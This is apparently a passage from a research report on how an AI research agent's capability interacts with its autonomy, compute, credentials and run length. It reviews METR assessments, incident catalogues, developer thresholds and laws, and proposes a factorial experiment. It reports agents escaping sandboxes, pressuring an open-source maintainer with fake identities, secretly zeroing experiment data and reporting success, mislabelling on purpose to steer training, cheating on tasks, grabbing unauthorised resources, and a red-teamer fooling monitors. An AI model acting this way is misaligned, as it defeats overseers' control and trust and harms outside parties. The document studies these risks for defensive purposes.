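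The paper argues for taking the highest score because no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. Its example is a system that supports human decisions and handles regulated data. The system scores 3 for data sensitivity, but its average of only 1.42 would hide that danger.

This is a good argument against averaging, but it doesn't show whether risks add or multiply. Applying the highest-score rule to the incident rates in the first table would give the strong model with wide grants a 4, the larger of 3 and 4, and the interaction would be −2. Once one property is bad enough, making another worse doesn't change the tier. A research agent with cluster credentials could be in the same top tier as one that also has no sign-off and a two-week run, even though the second may be far more dangerous.

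The framework also has no score for the model's capability. Users are supposed to reassess an agent when its capabilities change, but replacing a weak model with a strong one wouldn't by itself change any of the twelve scores.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose three tiers that determine who may use an AI system and on what terms, from open access for learning to tightly controlled access for the most powerful systems. A system's tier is the highest that any of four axes indicates: capability, autonomy, the consequences of its field of use, and its intended use and safety record.

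They say that autonomy "multiplies the consequence" of a misuse or malfunction, and use this to justify placing highly autonomous systems in a higher tier. They cite two earlier papers for the claim but give no data or calculation of their own. They also observe that two equally capable systems can pose very different risks if one acts more autonomously. That would also be true if the effects added instead of multiplying, since wide grants raise the rate from 3 to 6 in the additive version of the table.

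The tier rule doesn't follow from multiplying capability by autonomy. Suppose each multiplies harm by some factor, and a system enters the top tier when either factor reaches 5. A system with factors of 4 and 4 would multiply harm by 16 but stay in the middle tier, while a system with factors of 5 and 1 would enter the top tier despite multiplying harm by only 5.

Toh and Jain also leave the question open, because they do not specify the risk function. Their equations require permitted access to shrink or stay the same as capability or autonomy rises, which is compatible with both answers. Deciding between them would require knowing how the effect of autonomy on risk changes as capability increases. This is the cross-derivative ∂²*R*/∂*C*∂*A*, where *R* is risk, *C* is capability and *A* is autonomy. It is zero if the effects add and positive if they multiply.

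Taking the highest score has a practical advantage, however, because it only requires that the scores rank risk in the right order. Adding or multiplying scores treats them as measured quantities, and nobody has shown that a score of 3 means 50% more risk than a score of 2. A framework could take the highest score and still account for combinations by listing a few that automatically raise the tier, such as a strong model with cluster credentials and no sign-off.

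### Which models to restrict most

Suppose a company runs its weak model and its strong model 1,000 times each with broad permissions, and has enough reviewers to narrow the permissions of only one. Restricting the weak model would prevent 3 incidents. Restricting the strong one would prevent 3 if the effects of capability and permissions add, and 9 if they multiply. A company that doesn't know which is true should therefore restrict the strong model, if both restrictions have equal downsides.

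Restricting the strong model may lose more useful work than restricting the weak one, because the strong model probably does more useful research when it has wide permissions. If it loses three times as much, then in the multiplying case the company prevents the same number of incidents per unit of lost work whichever model it restricts (9 ÷ 3 for the strong model and 3 ÷ 1 for the weak one). In the adding case, it would do better to restrict the weak model. So even if the effects multiply, the most capable model is the best one to restrict only if harm grows faster than usefulness as models improve.

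The priority can reverse if most of the expected damage comes from accidents caused by incompetence. The company should then keep weak models away from shared systems, and it can give reliable ones more access. ExxonMobil's capability cap follows this reasoning. If the main danger is sabotage, a strong model's greater skill at avoiding detection is a reason to give it less access. A company can apply both rules by restricting different things. For example, it could deny a weak model permission to delete shared data and require an independent check of any safety conclusion a strong model reaches.

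The choice of safeguards also depends on whether factors multiply or add. When the factors on one route to harm multiply, a safeguard that brings any of them close to zero removes most of that route's risk. For example, if an agent can delete only its own files, the length of its run matters much less for the safety of other people's data. But this limit doesn't prevent misleading results, which need their own check because their risk adds to the risk of data loss.

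If a model can often get around its formal limits, the company should first find out how well those limits hold. In the earlier example, narrow grants prevent 9 incidents if the strong model never escapes and only 3 if it escapes two times in three. If the company can't make the limits hold, it may have to run the model less or keep it off sensitive systems.

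## What tests and incidents show when access differs

The most direct way to learn how wider access affects an agent is to run the same model with narrow and wide access and compare the results. Repeating this with a second model would show whether access matters more for one model than the other. Few published studies do this. Most of the evidence comes from agents that already had wide access, so it shows what can go wrong more clearly than which permission made the difference.

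### METR's assessment of four companies

The broadest outside review of agents inside AI companies is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one covering all four.

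METR assessed whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It sorted its evidence into means (what harm agents are capable of), motive (whether they might attempt it) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. It expected that to change substantially within months and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

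According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment and stealth. *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, mentions a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as possible. It made no money in any of the four runs.

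Most of the evidence about agents' motives comes from cases of cheating on tasks. On one programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts once METR had made the task hard enough. Companies report much lower rates in their own documents. 80,000 Hours attributes the difference to task difficulty, because cheating becomes very common only when a task is extremely hard or impossible. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent did something egregious to gain long-term power.

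One of METR's cases suggests that restricting an agent's resources can give it a motive to seek more. Opus 4.6 had instructions to use a particular older model through an account, but the account had run out of credit, so Opus searched online for a free model and used that instead. A tight compute budget limits what an agent can waste, but it may also make the agent more likely to look for resources elsewhere. If so, compute affects an agent's propensity to overreach as well as its opportunity to do so, and an experiment that varied only the budget could find that the smaller budget caused more overreach.

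Agents typically have the permissions of the employee who runs them, which usually include starting jobs in the cloud. An agent that misused them would gain only enough computing power to run about one copy of a leading model. Access to model weights was more restricted at some companies. 80,000 Hours says that OpenAI and Anthropic required two people to approve it, that Google DeepMind planned to do the same, and that Meta had no publicly known rule of this kind.

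A METR researcher, David Rein, also spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misaligned Claude. He disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, though METR says the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also covered his notes and brainstorming. He then wrote 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for defeating the monitoring, and Anthropic's best internal models scored close to chance when asked to tell them apart. Rein expected the company to catch a deeply misaligned model within days, or weeks at most.

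Rein's exercise was an informal test of how capability matters when access is fixed. Rein had roughly the same permissions as an agent but, as a more skilled attacker, got further with them than a model could. This fits the view that wide access becomes more dangerous as models improve. But the exercise involved one person at one company, and nobody repeated it with narrow permissions. Rein might have outperformed the models by just as much under those conditions.

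METR acknowledges the limits of its pilot. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information, and each could redact or anonymise what it had shared. METR pointed out redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. To protect its relationships with the companies, it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, although comparing companies with different access rules is one of the few ways the effect of those rules might be detected.

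### A catalogue of 44 incidents

For the same project, METR began collecting cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 as of June 2026. Each incident has one score for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and another for deception (the steps it took to avoid detection or hide what it had done). Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Claude Opus 4.7 ranks the incidents within each tier.

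Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident. However, the catalogue would probably not include an agent that did erase the evidence.

The contents of the list depend heavily on who published what. Anthropic's recent system cards, the documents that accompany new models, supplied 21 incidents, 13 of which involved Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI supplied three through a blog post, and companies in the assessment shared two anonymously. The other 18 come from METR's own tests, where it found more than 100 cheating solutions and kept the most interesting. Mythos Preview might be unusually prone to overreach, or Anthropic might have described its behaviour in more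 detail than is usual.

A catalogue like this also doesn't include the total number of runs, so it can't show how incident rates differ with access. Ten incidents among agents with cluster credentials would be a lower rate than two among agents without them if the first group had a million runs and the second had a thousand.

### Tests with a live internet connection

Incidents provide more detail about internet access than about any other permission. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers a review of 141,006 test runs. Six of those runs produced three of the four break-ins described earlier, all through internet connections left open by accident.

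The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, deliberately tests models with open internet access and some safety filters off to find out what they can do, according to its *Incident Report*. In 9 of 43 cybertesting runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Scientific American reports that the agent created fake identities and pressed a maintainer of a real open-source project to approve malicious code. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also took a couple of unsanctioned actions.

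The roughly 5,000-fold difference between AISI's rate (nine of 43 runs, or 21%) and Anthropic's (six of 141,006, or about 0.004%) does not measure the effect of internet access. AISI's figure is for a single model and counts any harmful step outside the test's scope, whereas Anthropic counted break-ins by many models. Anthropic also included every run in which Claude could have obtained a connection, and many of those runs may never have had one. Anthropic warns that even its own three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

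In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported four groups of milder cases from both evaluations and everyday internal use. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies, briefed the White House and described the real-world impact as minimal.

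The company then cut off live web access in its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This should prevent harm to outside websites during tests for as long as the block holds. It doesn't cover internal use, where some of the original cases occurred, and it won't show whether the models have become less willing to work around a restriction. Evaluations without a live connection may also reveal less about how a model behaves when it has one.

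### Agents in simulated high-stakes roles

Simulations let researchers give every model the same access. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) placed models from six developers in invented jobs with realistic files, messages and tools. An AI auditor played out each scenario 20 times per model, and GPT-5.5 classified the results.

In the scenario closest to AI research, an agent objects to an alignment experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on its own states. The project lead overrules the objection and schedules the experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without authorisation in 19 of 20 runs, and in 11 of those 19 it hid what it had done. In one run, it replaced the experiment's key data with zeros, so the training finished normally but had no real effect, and then reported a routine success. It admitted the change only when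 the project lead asked directly.

Kimi K2.6 hid an intervention in one run, and the other ten models hid none in 200 runs. Open interventions were much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or changed the experiment in 13 of 20 runs but told the team each time.

Hidden interventions are the greater risk to a company, but 20 runs per model give only a rough estimate of how often they happen. Gemini intervened covertly in 11 of its 20 runs, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 34% to 74%, and a model with no hidden interventions in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to 16%. Lynch and colleagues also developed the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so other models might fail in versions that nobody tried. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini's output stated that it might be in a test, more often than any other model's.

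Results varied just as widely in a scenario about fraud, where a company founder asks an agent to tidy up records that show a suspicious payment. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. The models had the same files and tools, so access can't explain the differences.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found no confirmed sabotage when they tested four leading models as coding assistants in an AI lab, but two Claude models frequently refused to help with safety research. These results don't conflict with those of Lynch and colleagues, who used different models and scenarios and were deliberately searching for failures.

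Before the sabotage in the first simulation, the project lead had taken away the agent's permission to post in the channel where the team made decisions. This narrowed the agent's access, but it also removed one way to object openly. Running the same scenario with the permission intact would show whether losing it makes hidden interventions more likely.

### Changing one condition at a time

After the break-ins at real organisations, Anthropic restarted the model from chosen points in the record of the Mythos 5 incident, changed one detail each time and checked whether it still took the harmful action. At one point, stronger clues that the target was real raised the share of runs in which the model's output described it as real from about 11% to 88%. The model took the harmful action in about 45% of runs both with and without the stronger clues. An explicit statement that the system was live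 on the public internet always stopped the model from using its original route, but in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The researchers also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since. Without a reminder, it never stopped. An instruction given at the start of a two-week run may have little effect by the end, which is another reason to enforce limits in software. However, these edits changed what the model knew without changing its access.

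Anthropic also tested different models in the same simulated copy of the incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. A newer model with the same access can therefore be considerably safer. The newer models took the harmful action only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better on a real system, or worse if they mistook it for a simulation.

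In one experiment, Lynch and colleagues slightly changed what a model was allowed to do. They asked models to grade 18 transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The right label was "non-compliant", but the prompt explained that this label would be used to train models not to refuse such instructions. Many Claude models knowingly gave the wrong label. The researchers then added a third option, declining to label.

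| Model | Wrong labels without the option | Wrong labels with the option | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 26.7% | −55.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 16.7% | −57.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 4.4% | −81.2 |

Based on these figures, the option reduced wrong labels by about 26 points more for Mythos Preview than for the weaker Sonnet 4.6. A small change in what the models were allowed to do therefore had a larger effect on the stronger one.

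This falls far short of showing that cluster credentials are more dangerous when a strong model has them. The new option gave the models a harmless way out, while credentials give an agent more ways to do damage. Each percentage also comes from 90 answers about the same 18 transcripts, which provide less information than answers about 90 different transcripts would. None of the Claude models used the extra freedom to give the right label; they mostly declined.

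When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that the wrong label rather than the correct one would train refusals away, Opus 4.8's rate of wrong labels fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. The model was grading partly by how its labels would affect training. An agent that decides which safety results count might do the same, so the experiment still matters for companies that let agents judge research results.

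### Why existing records can't measure the interaction

Companies tend to give their strongest models the widest access, which leaves few runs in the two mixed cases. For example, a company might have records of 10,000 runs, with 4,500 by a weak model with narrow access, 4,500 by a strong model with wide access, and 500 in each mixed case. Suppose the effects multiply, as in the earlier example, so the true incident rates per 1,000 runs are 1 for the weak model with narrow access, 12 for the strong model with wide access, and 3 and 4 for the mixed cases. The mixed cases would then produce about two incidents each. The company's estimate of the interaction would be 6 per 1,000, give or take 8, so it couldn't rule out zero. If it had split the same 10,000 runs equally among the four cases, the margin would be about 5.5, just small enough to rule out zero.

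Larger records would shrink that margin, but the comparison could still mislead because access also depends on the task. Suppose agents cheat on 2% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, whatever their access. A company has 500 tasks of each kind, and gives wide access for 400 of the hard tasks and 50 of the easy ones. Its records will show cheating in 18% of runs with wide access and 5% of runs with narrow access. Wide access will appear to more than triple the cheating rate, even though it has no effect. METR found that cheating rises steeply with task difficulty, so real records could mislead in the same way.

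Incident counts also depend on where people look. Anthropic's July review missed a set of transcripts with internet access, and the company found a fourth break-in only when it assembled records for METR in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked relevant, without finding another case as severe. Few companies search this thoroughly, and companies have good reason to watch their most privileged agents most closely. If incidents are equally common in wide-access and narrow-access runs, but a company reviews half of the former and a tenth of the latter, the rate will look five times higher with wide access. Wide-access incidents can also be undercounted. Nobody was monitoring the agent that deleted other people's jobs on Anthropic's cluster, despite its access.

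### An experiment that could measure it

A factorial experiment avoids most of these problems by testing every combination of settings and assigning tasks to them at random. It could use a weak and a strong model, with two settings for each grant of access. Compute and credentials need separate settings, because some of the worst things an agent can do with credentials take almost no compute.

| Grant | Narrow | Wide |
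|---|---|---|
| Judgment | Researchers fix the measure of success | The agent chooses the measure |
| Launching experiments | A scripted reviewer checks each one | No approval |
| Run length | 2 hours | 16 hours |
| Compute | 5 GPU-hours | 50 GPU-hours |
| Credentials | The agent's own folder | The whole test cluster |

Testing two models with each of five grants either given or withheld makes 64 combinations. All runs would take place on a sealed imitation of a research cluster, so they could not harm anyone outside the test. The cluster would contain decoy datasets and training jobs that appear to belong to colleagues, and deleting a decoy would count as data loss. Some tasks would ask for an improvement that the researchers know to be impossible, so any report of success would count as a misleading result. The researchers would log every run completely and in the same way.

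One experiment could cover every grant. Half of all runs have wide credentials and half have narrow ones, and every other setting is split the same way, so each run contributes to all five comparisons between the models. The number of runs needed depends mainly on how often the stand-in harm occurs. The table below gives the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting an interaction at the 5% significance level, if the effects of the model and a grant multiply.

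| Weak, narrow | Strong, narrow | Weak, wide | Strong, wide | Total runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 17,300 |
| 1% | 3% | 4% | 12% | 1,600 |
| 5% | 15% | 20% | 60% | 200 |

These are minimums because the calculation assumes that every run is independent. If the researchers run each task five times, and results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, they need three times as many runs.

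The small grants keep the cost manageable. At $2 per GPU-hour, 17,300 runs would use at most about $950,000 of compute, plus the cost of running the agents. With the two-week runs and 50,000 GPU-hours of the earlier example, the wide half alone could cost $865 million and take 2.9 million hours of agent time. However, the cheaper experiment can't detect problems that appear only in the second week.

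Harder tasks would reduce the number of runs needed even further, since they make misbehaviour common enough to study in a few hundred runs. But an interaction found on nearly impossible tasks may not hold for ordinary research, and METR gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misalignment in its assessment. A sensible compromise would be to start with about 1,600 runs on hard tasks, then check the largest effects on ordinary tasks.

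Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved very differently in the same simulation, so a difference in behavior between two models may come from their training rather than their capability. Testing several models at each level of capability would help separate these causes. Researchers should also record harmful attempts separately from successes, because a weak model may attempt harm as often as a stronger one but fail.

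The hardest problem is that strong models may recognise the test. Suppose that, in the middle row of the table, the strong model recognises the decoys in half of its runs and behaves perfectly in those, while the weak model never notices them. The strong model's measured rates would fall to 1.5% and 6%, and the interaction would fall from 6 percentage points to 1.5. Researchers might then conclude that access matters about equally for both models, because the strong model's ability to spot the decoys had hidden most of the difference.

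## Limits set by developers and governments

Companies and governments have had to limit research agents without waiting for an experiment to measure which permissions matter most. They can base a limit on what a model can do, so that a company adds safeguards when a new model passes some test. They can also base it on what people allow the model to do, so that the company adds safeguards when someone extends a run to two weeks or gives it cluster credentials, even if the model hasn't changed.

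Most existing limits are based on a model's capabilities, with a few references to use and access. A limit based on capability is the same for a copy in a sealed environment as for a copy with credentials to a computing cluster. A limit based on the access an agent is granted stays the same when a company gives an old job to a much stronger model, and it offers no protection if the agent can take access it wasn't given.

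### Thresholds at three companies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, combines autonomy and resource access in one of its "capability or usage" thresholds. The threshold covers AI systems that are "highly relied on and have extensive access to sensitive assets". The systems must also have a moderate capacity for subterfuge and for autonomous, goal-directed work, so that they could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to systems that AI companies use heavily themselves, because these could influence how their successors are trained and the evidence about their safety.

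Another threshold concerns automated research. Anthropic would consider it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It would also be met if the pace of AI progress doubled and automation was a plausible reason. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, 3-fold from more hardware and 3-fold from better algorithms. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity might not be enough to meet the threshold, since it wouldn't necessarily double the pace of progress.

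OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks self-improvement as a dangerous capability. In the 2025 version, a model rates "High" if it helps each researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would have in 2024. It rates "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of this would be a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. A High rating requires safeguards before deployment, and a Critical rating also requires them during development.

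Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework defined two levels for machine-learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the automation level if it could do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a comparable cost. Clymer and colleagues quote an earlier DeepMind description of the danger that focuses more on people misusing such models than on agents acting on their own.

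| Threshold | Could wider grants trigger it without a new model? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: sabotage in high-stakes settings | Yes, if the model is already capable enough |
| Anthropic: replacing research staff | No |
| Anthropic: doubled pace of progress | Yes, if the grants speed up research enough |
| OpenAI: High self-improvement | Perhaps, since it depends on how much the model helps |
| Google DeepMind: acceleration | Yes, if the grants speed up research enough |
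| Google DeepMind: automation | No |

Thresholds based on the pace of progress reflect grants of autonomy or resources to agents, but only after a delay. A company can only measure its pace over months, and the result is uncertain. METR's October estimate of 1.9 times the historical rate is too imprecise to show whether Anthropic's pace has at least doubled. It also covers clearly defined tasks, while Anthropic's threshold concerns capabilities overall. By contrast, a company's records show a change in run length or compute budget on the day it happens.

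Under Anthropic's policy, crossing a threshold doesn't automatically trigger any restrictions. Anthropic recommends that any developer whose systems cross one make a strong argument that those systems won't commit sabotage, likely based in part on compartmentalization, monitoring and code review. But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't promise to follow it alone. It mainly commits to describing the risk and its safeguards in public reports every three to six months.

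One of Anthropic's reporting duties depends on the autonomy and resources a model is given. The company's risk reports must cover any internal model it deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". If such a model poses significantly more risk than those already analysed in public, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis. The policy sets no threshold for "large-scale" in agents, hours or GPU-hours, so Anthropic decides when the duty begins.

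### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low" because it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was far from being able to fully automate research. METR reviewed that assessment in May and found that the evidence didn't adequately support it.

Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to the sample size and to the coarseness and framing of the questions. It had found in earlier research that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

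METR's other objection, which matters more for decisions about grants, is that Anthropic's argument largely concerned full automation and overlooked the possibility that agents might speed up research substantially before they could do all of it. A company could cause such a speed-up by widening the grants of a model that still needs people for the hardest decisions.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The rating was therefore probably correct, but the same survey would be a poor guide to a model close to the threshold. METR recommended a larger sample, finer answer options and other evidence that would give earlier warning. Records of grants could supply some of that evidence, such as the share of experiments that run without human approval.

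### The "bare minimum" proposals

Clymer and colleagues based their 2025 proposals on a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, companies, civil society and policymaking. They set out two thresholds and what developers should have in place before reaching each.

| By the time agents can | Developers should |
|---|---|
| Automate most internal research and engineering | Thoroughly understand how their systems are trained, tested and shown to be safe |
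| | Be able to detect agents that egregiously misuse compute |
| Dramatically speed up progress towards catastrophic capabilities | Quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks that this research creates |
| | Have security that stops people and AI systems from stealing critical software, such as model weights |

A company crosses the first threshold if it would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. The threshold measures reliance on agents, so a company could cross it by delegating more work to the models it already has.

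The other threshold depends more on capability alone. Agents cross it if they could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for instance within a year, using less than 100 times the compute that leading developers use for training and help from only a handful of people with generic technical skills. Clymer and colleagues say this may never happen, and they describe both thresholds as aids to discussion that don't trigger any action.

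The recommendation on compute covers both unauthorised training runs and large amounts of ordinary model use, such as an agent secretly researching how to defeat its monitors. The suggested tools include compute limits on experiments, monitoring, and a plan for shutting down an agent or cutting off its access. These tools have to work against an agent that is trying to evade them, unless the company has strong evidence that the agent is trustworthy.

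Looking for unusually heavy use would catch only some of this. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs supplies 240,000 GPU-hours a day. Training a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch would take the 410,000 GPU-hours estimated earlier and occupy the whole cluster for 41 hours, which someone would surely notice. Fine-tuning a model of that size takes about 29 GPU-hours, or 0.012% of one day's supply. To find a job that small, the company would have to match every job on the cluster to an experiment authorised by a person or an approved plan.

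### OpenAI's restrictions after July 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company's agents under evaluation got past their isolation and reached outside systems in July 2026. The company immediately paused research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided case by case which workloads could safely resume.

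For two weeks, OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release. This stage of training rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety.

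OpenAI tightened its controls partly because of the incident and partly because it had early evidence that its Astra model might be capable enough at hacking to rate Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that rating on 1 September, the first time the company had given it to a model in any category. The capability rule therefore had real consequences, mostly changes to the access OpenAI granted. The company isolated risky workloads more strictly, cut their routes to the internet and reduced the privileges that systems held permanently.

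OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more compute. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something concerning. If the alert is among the most severe, on-call staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

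An hour is short compared with a two-week run, but it is long enough for an agent to do some kinds of harm. Over a fast connection, an agent could copy a large model's weights in well under an hour. If the company also capped outgoing traffic, the copying would take more than a day, which would make the monitoring much more effective.

OpenAI has since automated part of the response. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes training without an internet connection and an automatic stop if monitors detect that a model has got online. After someone orders a research job to stop, the model's output ends within 35 seconds. By November the company was monitoring all internal model use that involves tools, according to *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026).

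OpenAI tested its newer monitoring on records from July and found that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. That is encouraging, but the company had improved the monitors specifically to recognise the behaviour in those records, so they may do worse on unfamiliar behaviour.

### Laws and codes

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is unusual in covering companies' internal use of their models. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from this use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must regularly send a summary of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Catastrophic risk under the law includes a model evading its developer's control or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, if either could cause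 more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage.

SB 53 doesn't limit run length, compute budgets or credentials. A company could expand all three and still comply, as long as it followed its own published framework and reported its assessments. But the law partly fills a gap that Clymer and colleagues pointed out in 2025. At the time, government institutes tested models before release but had no way to track the models that companies used for their own research.

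The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closer to addressing the four grants. It lists access to tools, access to computing power and the level of human oversight among the sources of risk that developers of the most powerful models should consider, but it doesn't set a maximum for any of them. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that under the EU rules, OpenAI has to revise its report on a model if further training changes the model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. Connecting a model to a new system could therefore require a new assessment even if the model stays the same.

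The EU rules are weaker on internal use. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company that keeps its strongest model for its own researchers may therefore have few duties under the Act when that model has been granted the most autonomy and resources. As written, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* goes further because it covers severe risks from developing, storing and using models as well as from deploying them.

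### A limit based on perplexity

In late November, OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far future systems may exceed human abilities. Under the plan, described in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. One proposed metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

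Both companies were discussing how to measure the model itself. A model has the same perplexity whether it works in a sealed folder or has administrator rights on a training cluster, and a better measure of capability would also give it the same score in both settings. The proposed safeguards could still account for the permissions and resources a model is given, because OpenAI wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor the model. A model is easier to monitor in an 8-hour run on isolated machines than in a two-week run with sub-agents. The proposal does not specify how a company would pass that check.

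### Widening grants in stages

A company can give a new model narrow permissions at first and widen them one at a time. The evidence the company needs before each step depends on how much damage that step makes possible.

Suppose the company will accept an expected loss of 0.1 days of work per run from each kind of harm. It can then tolerate one failure in 10 runs if each failure sets work back 1 day, but only one in 400 if each sets it back 40 days. The table shows how many runs without a failure the company would need to be 95% confident that the true failure rate is low enough.

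| Failure | Days lost each time | Highest acceptable rate | Runs needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion on isolated machines | 1 | 1 in 10 | 29 |
| Deletion on the shared cluster | 40 | 1 in 400 | about 1,200 |
| Sabotage that distorts a safety decision | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |

An agent's good record can justify the first step within days and access to the cluster within months. It isn't realistically enough to let the agent decide alone what a safety result means, particularly since an agent that successfully sabotaged research would also have a clean record.

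When a company expands an AI research agent's access to resources, it can sensibly start with more compute on isolated machines. This adds little risk of damage to other people's work, and the company can cut the compute budget again in a minute. Before raising the budget, the company should check that the scheduling software enforces it and that the agent's sub-agents share it.

The company could next double the run length in stages and look for new kinds of failure at each one, because results from 8-hour runs can't show whether the hazard rises later in a longer run. Runs would exceed two weeks at the sixth doubling.

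The company could then drop human sign-off for small, reversible experiments. The automated check that replaces it should catch at least as many planted dangerous experiments as human reviewers do in practice. Reviewers may catch few because of approval fatigue. Large or irreversible experiments would still need a person's approval.

Credentials for shared systems should come later and in small steps, such as read-only access before write access. Some privileges need never be granted. An agent that manages access controls, for example, could expand its own permissions. In April, Anthropic was using Claude Mythos Preview extensively as an autonomous agent with access to computing resources, but did not let it manage access controls.

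Agents should be given judgment over safety results last, if at all. They can safely take over parts of it earlier, such as choosing methods when people can check the outcome on data the agents have never seen. An outside body could confirm each stage, as with the proposed autonomy certificates, if the certificate stated the hours, GPU-hours and credentials.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It acknowledges that such documents can't yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. A company could also write a shorter document of this kind each time it gives an agent more autonomy or access to resources, stating what the agent may now do, what could go wrong and which observation would prove the company wrong.

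### When to narrow them again

Before a company expands an agent's autonomy or access, it should decide what would make it reverse the change, because a project will later depend on the expansion. A single serious event, such as an agent disabling a monitor or using credentials nobody gave it, should be enough. Anthropic made this kind of reversal in October, when it suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations.

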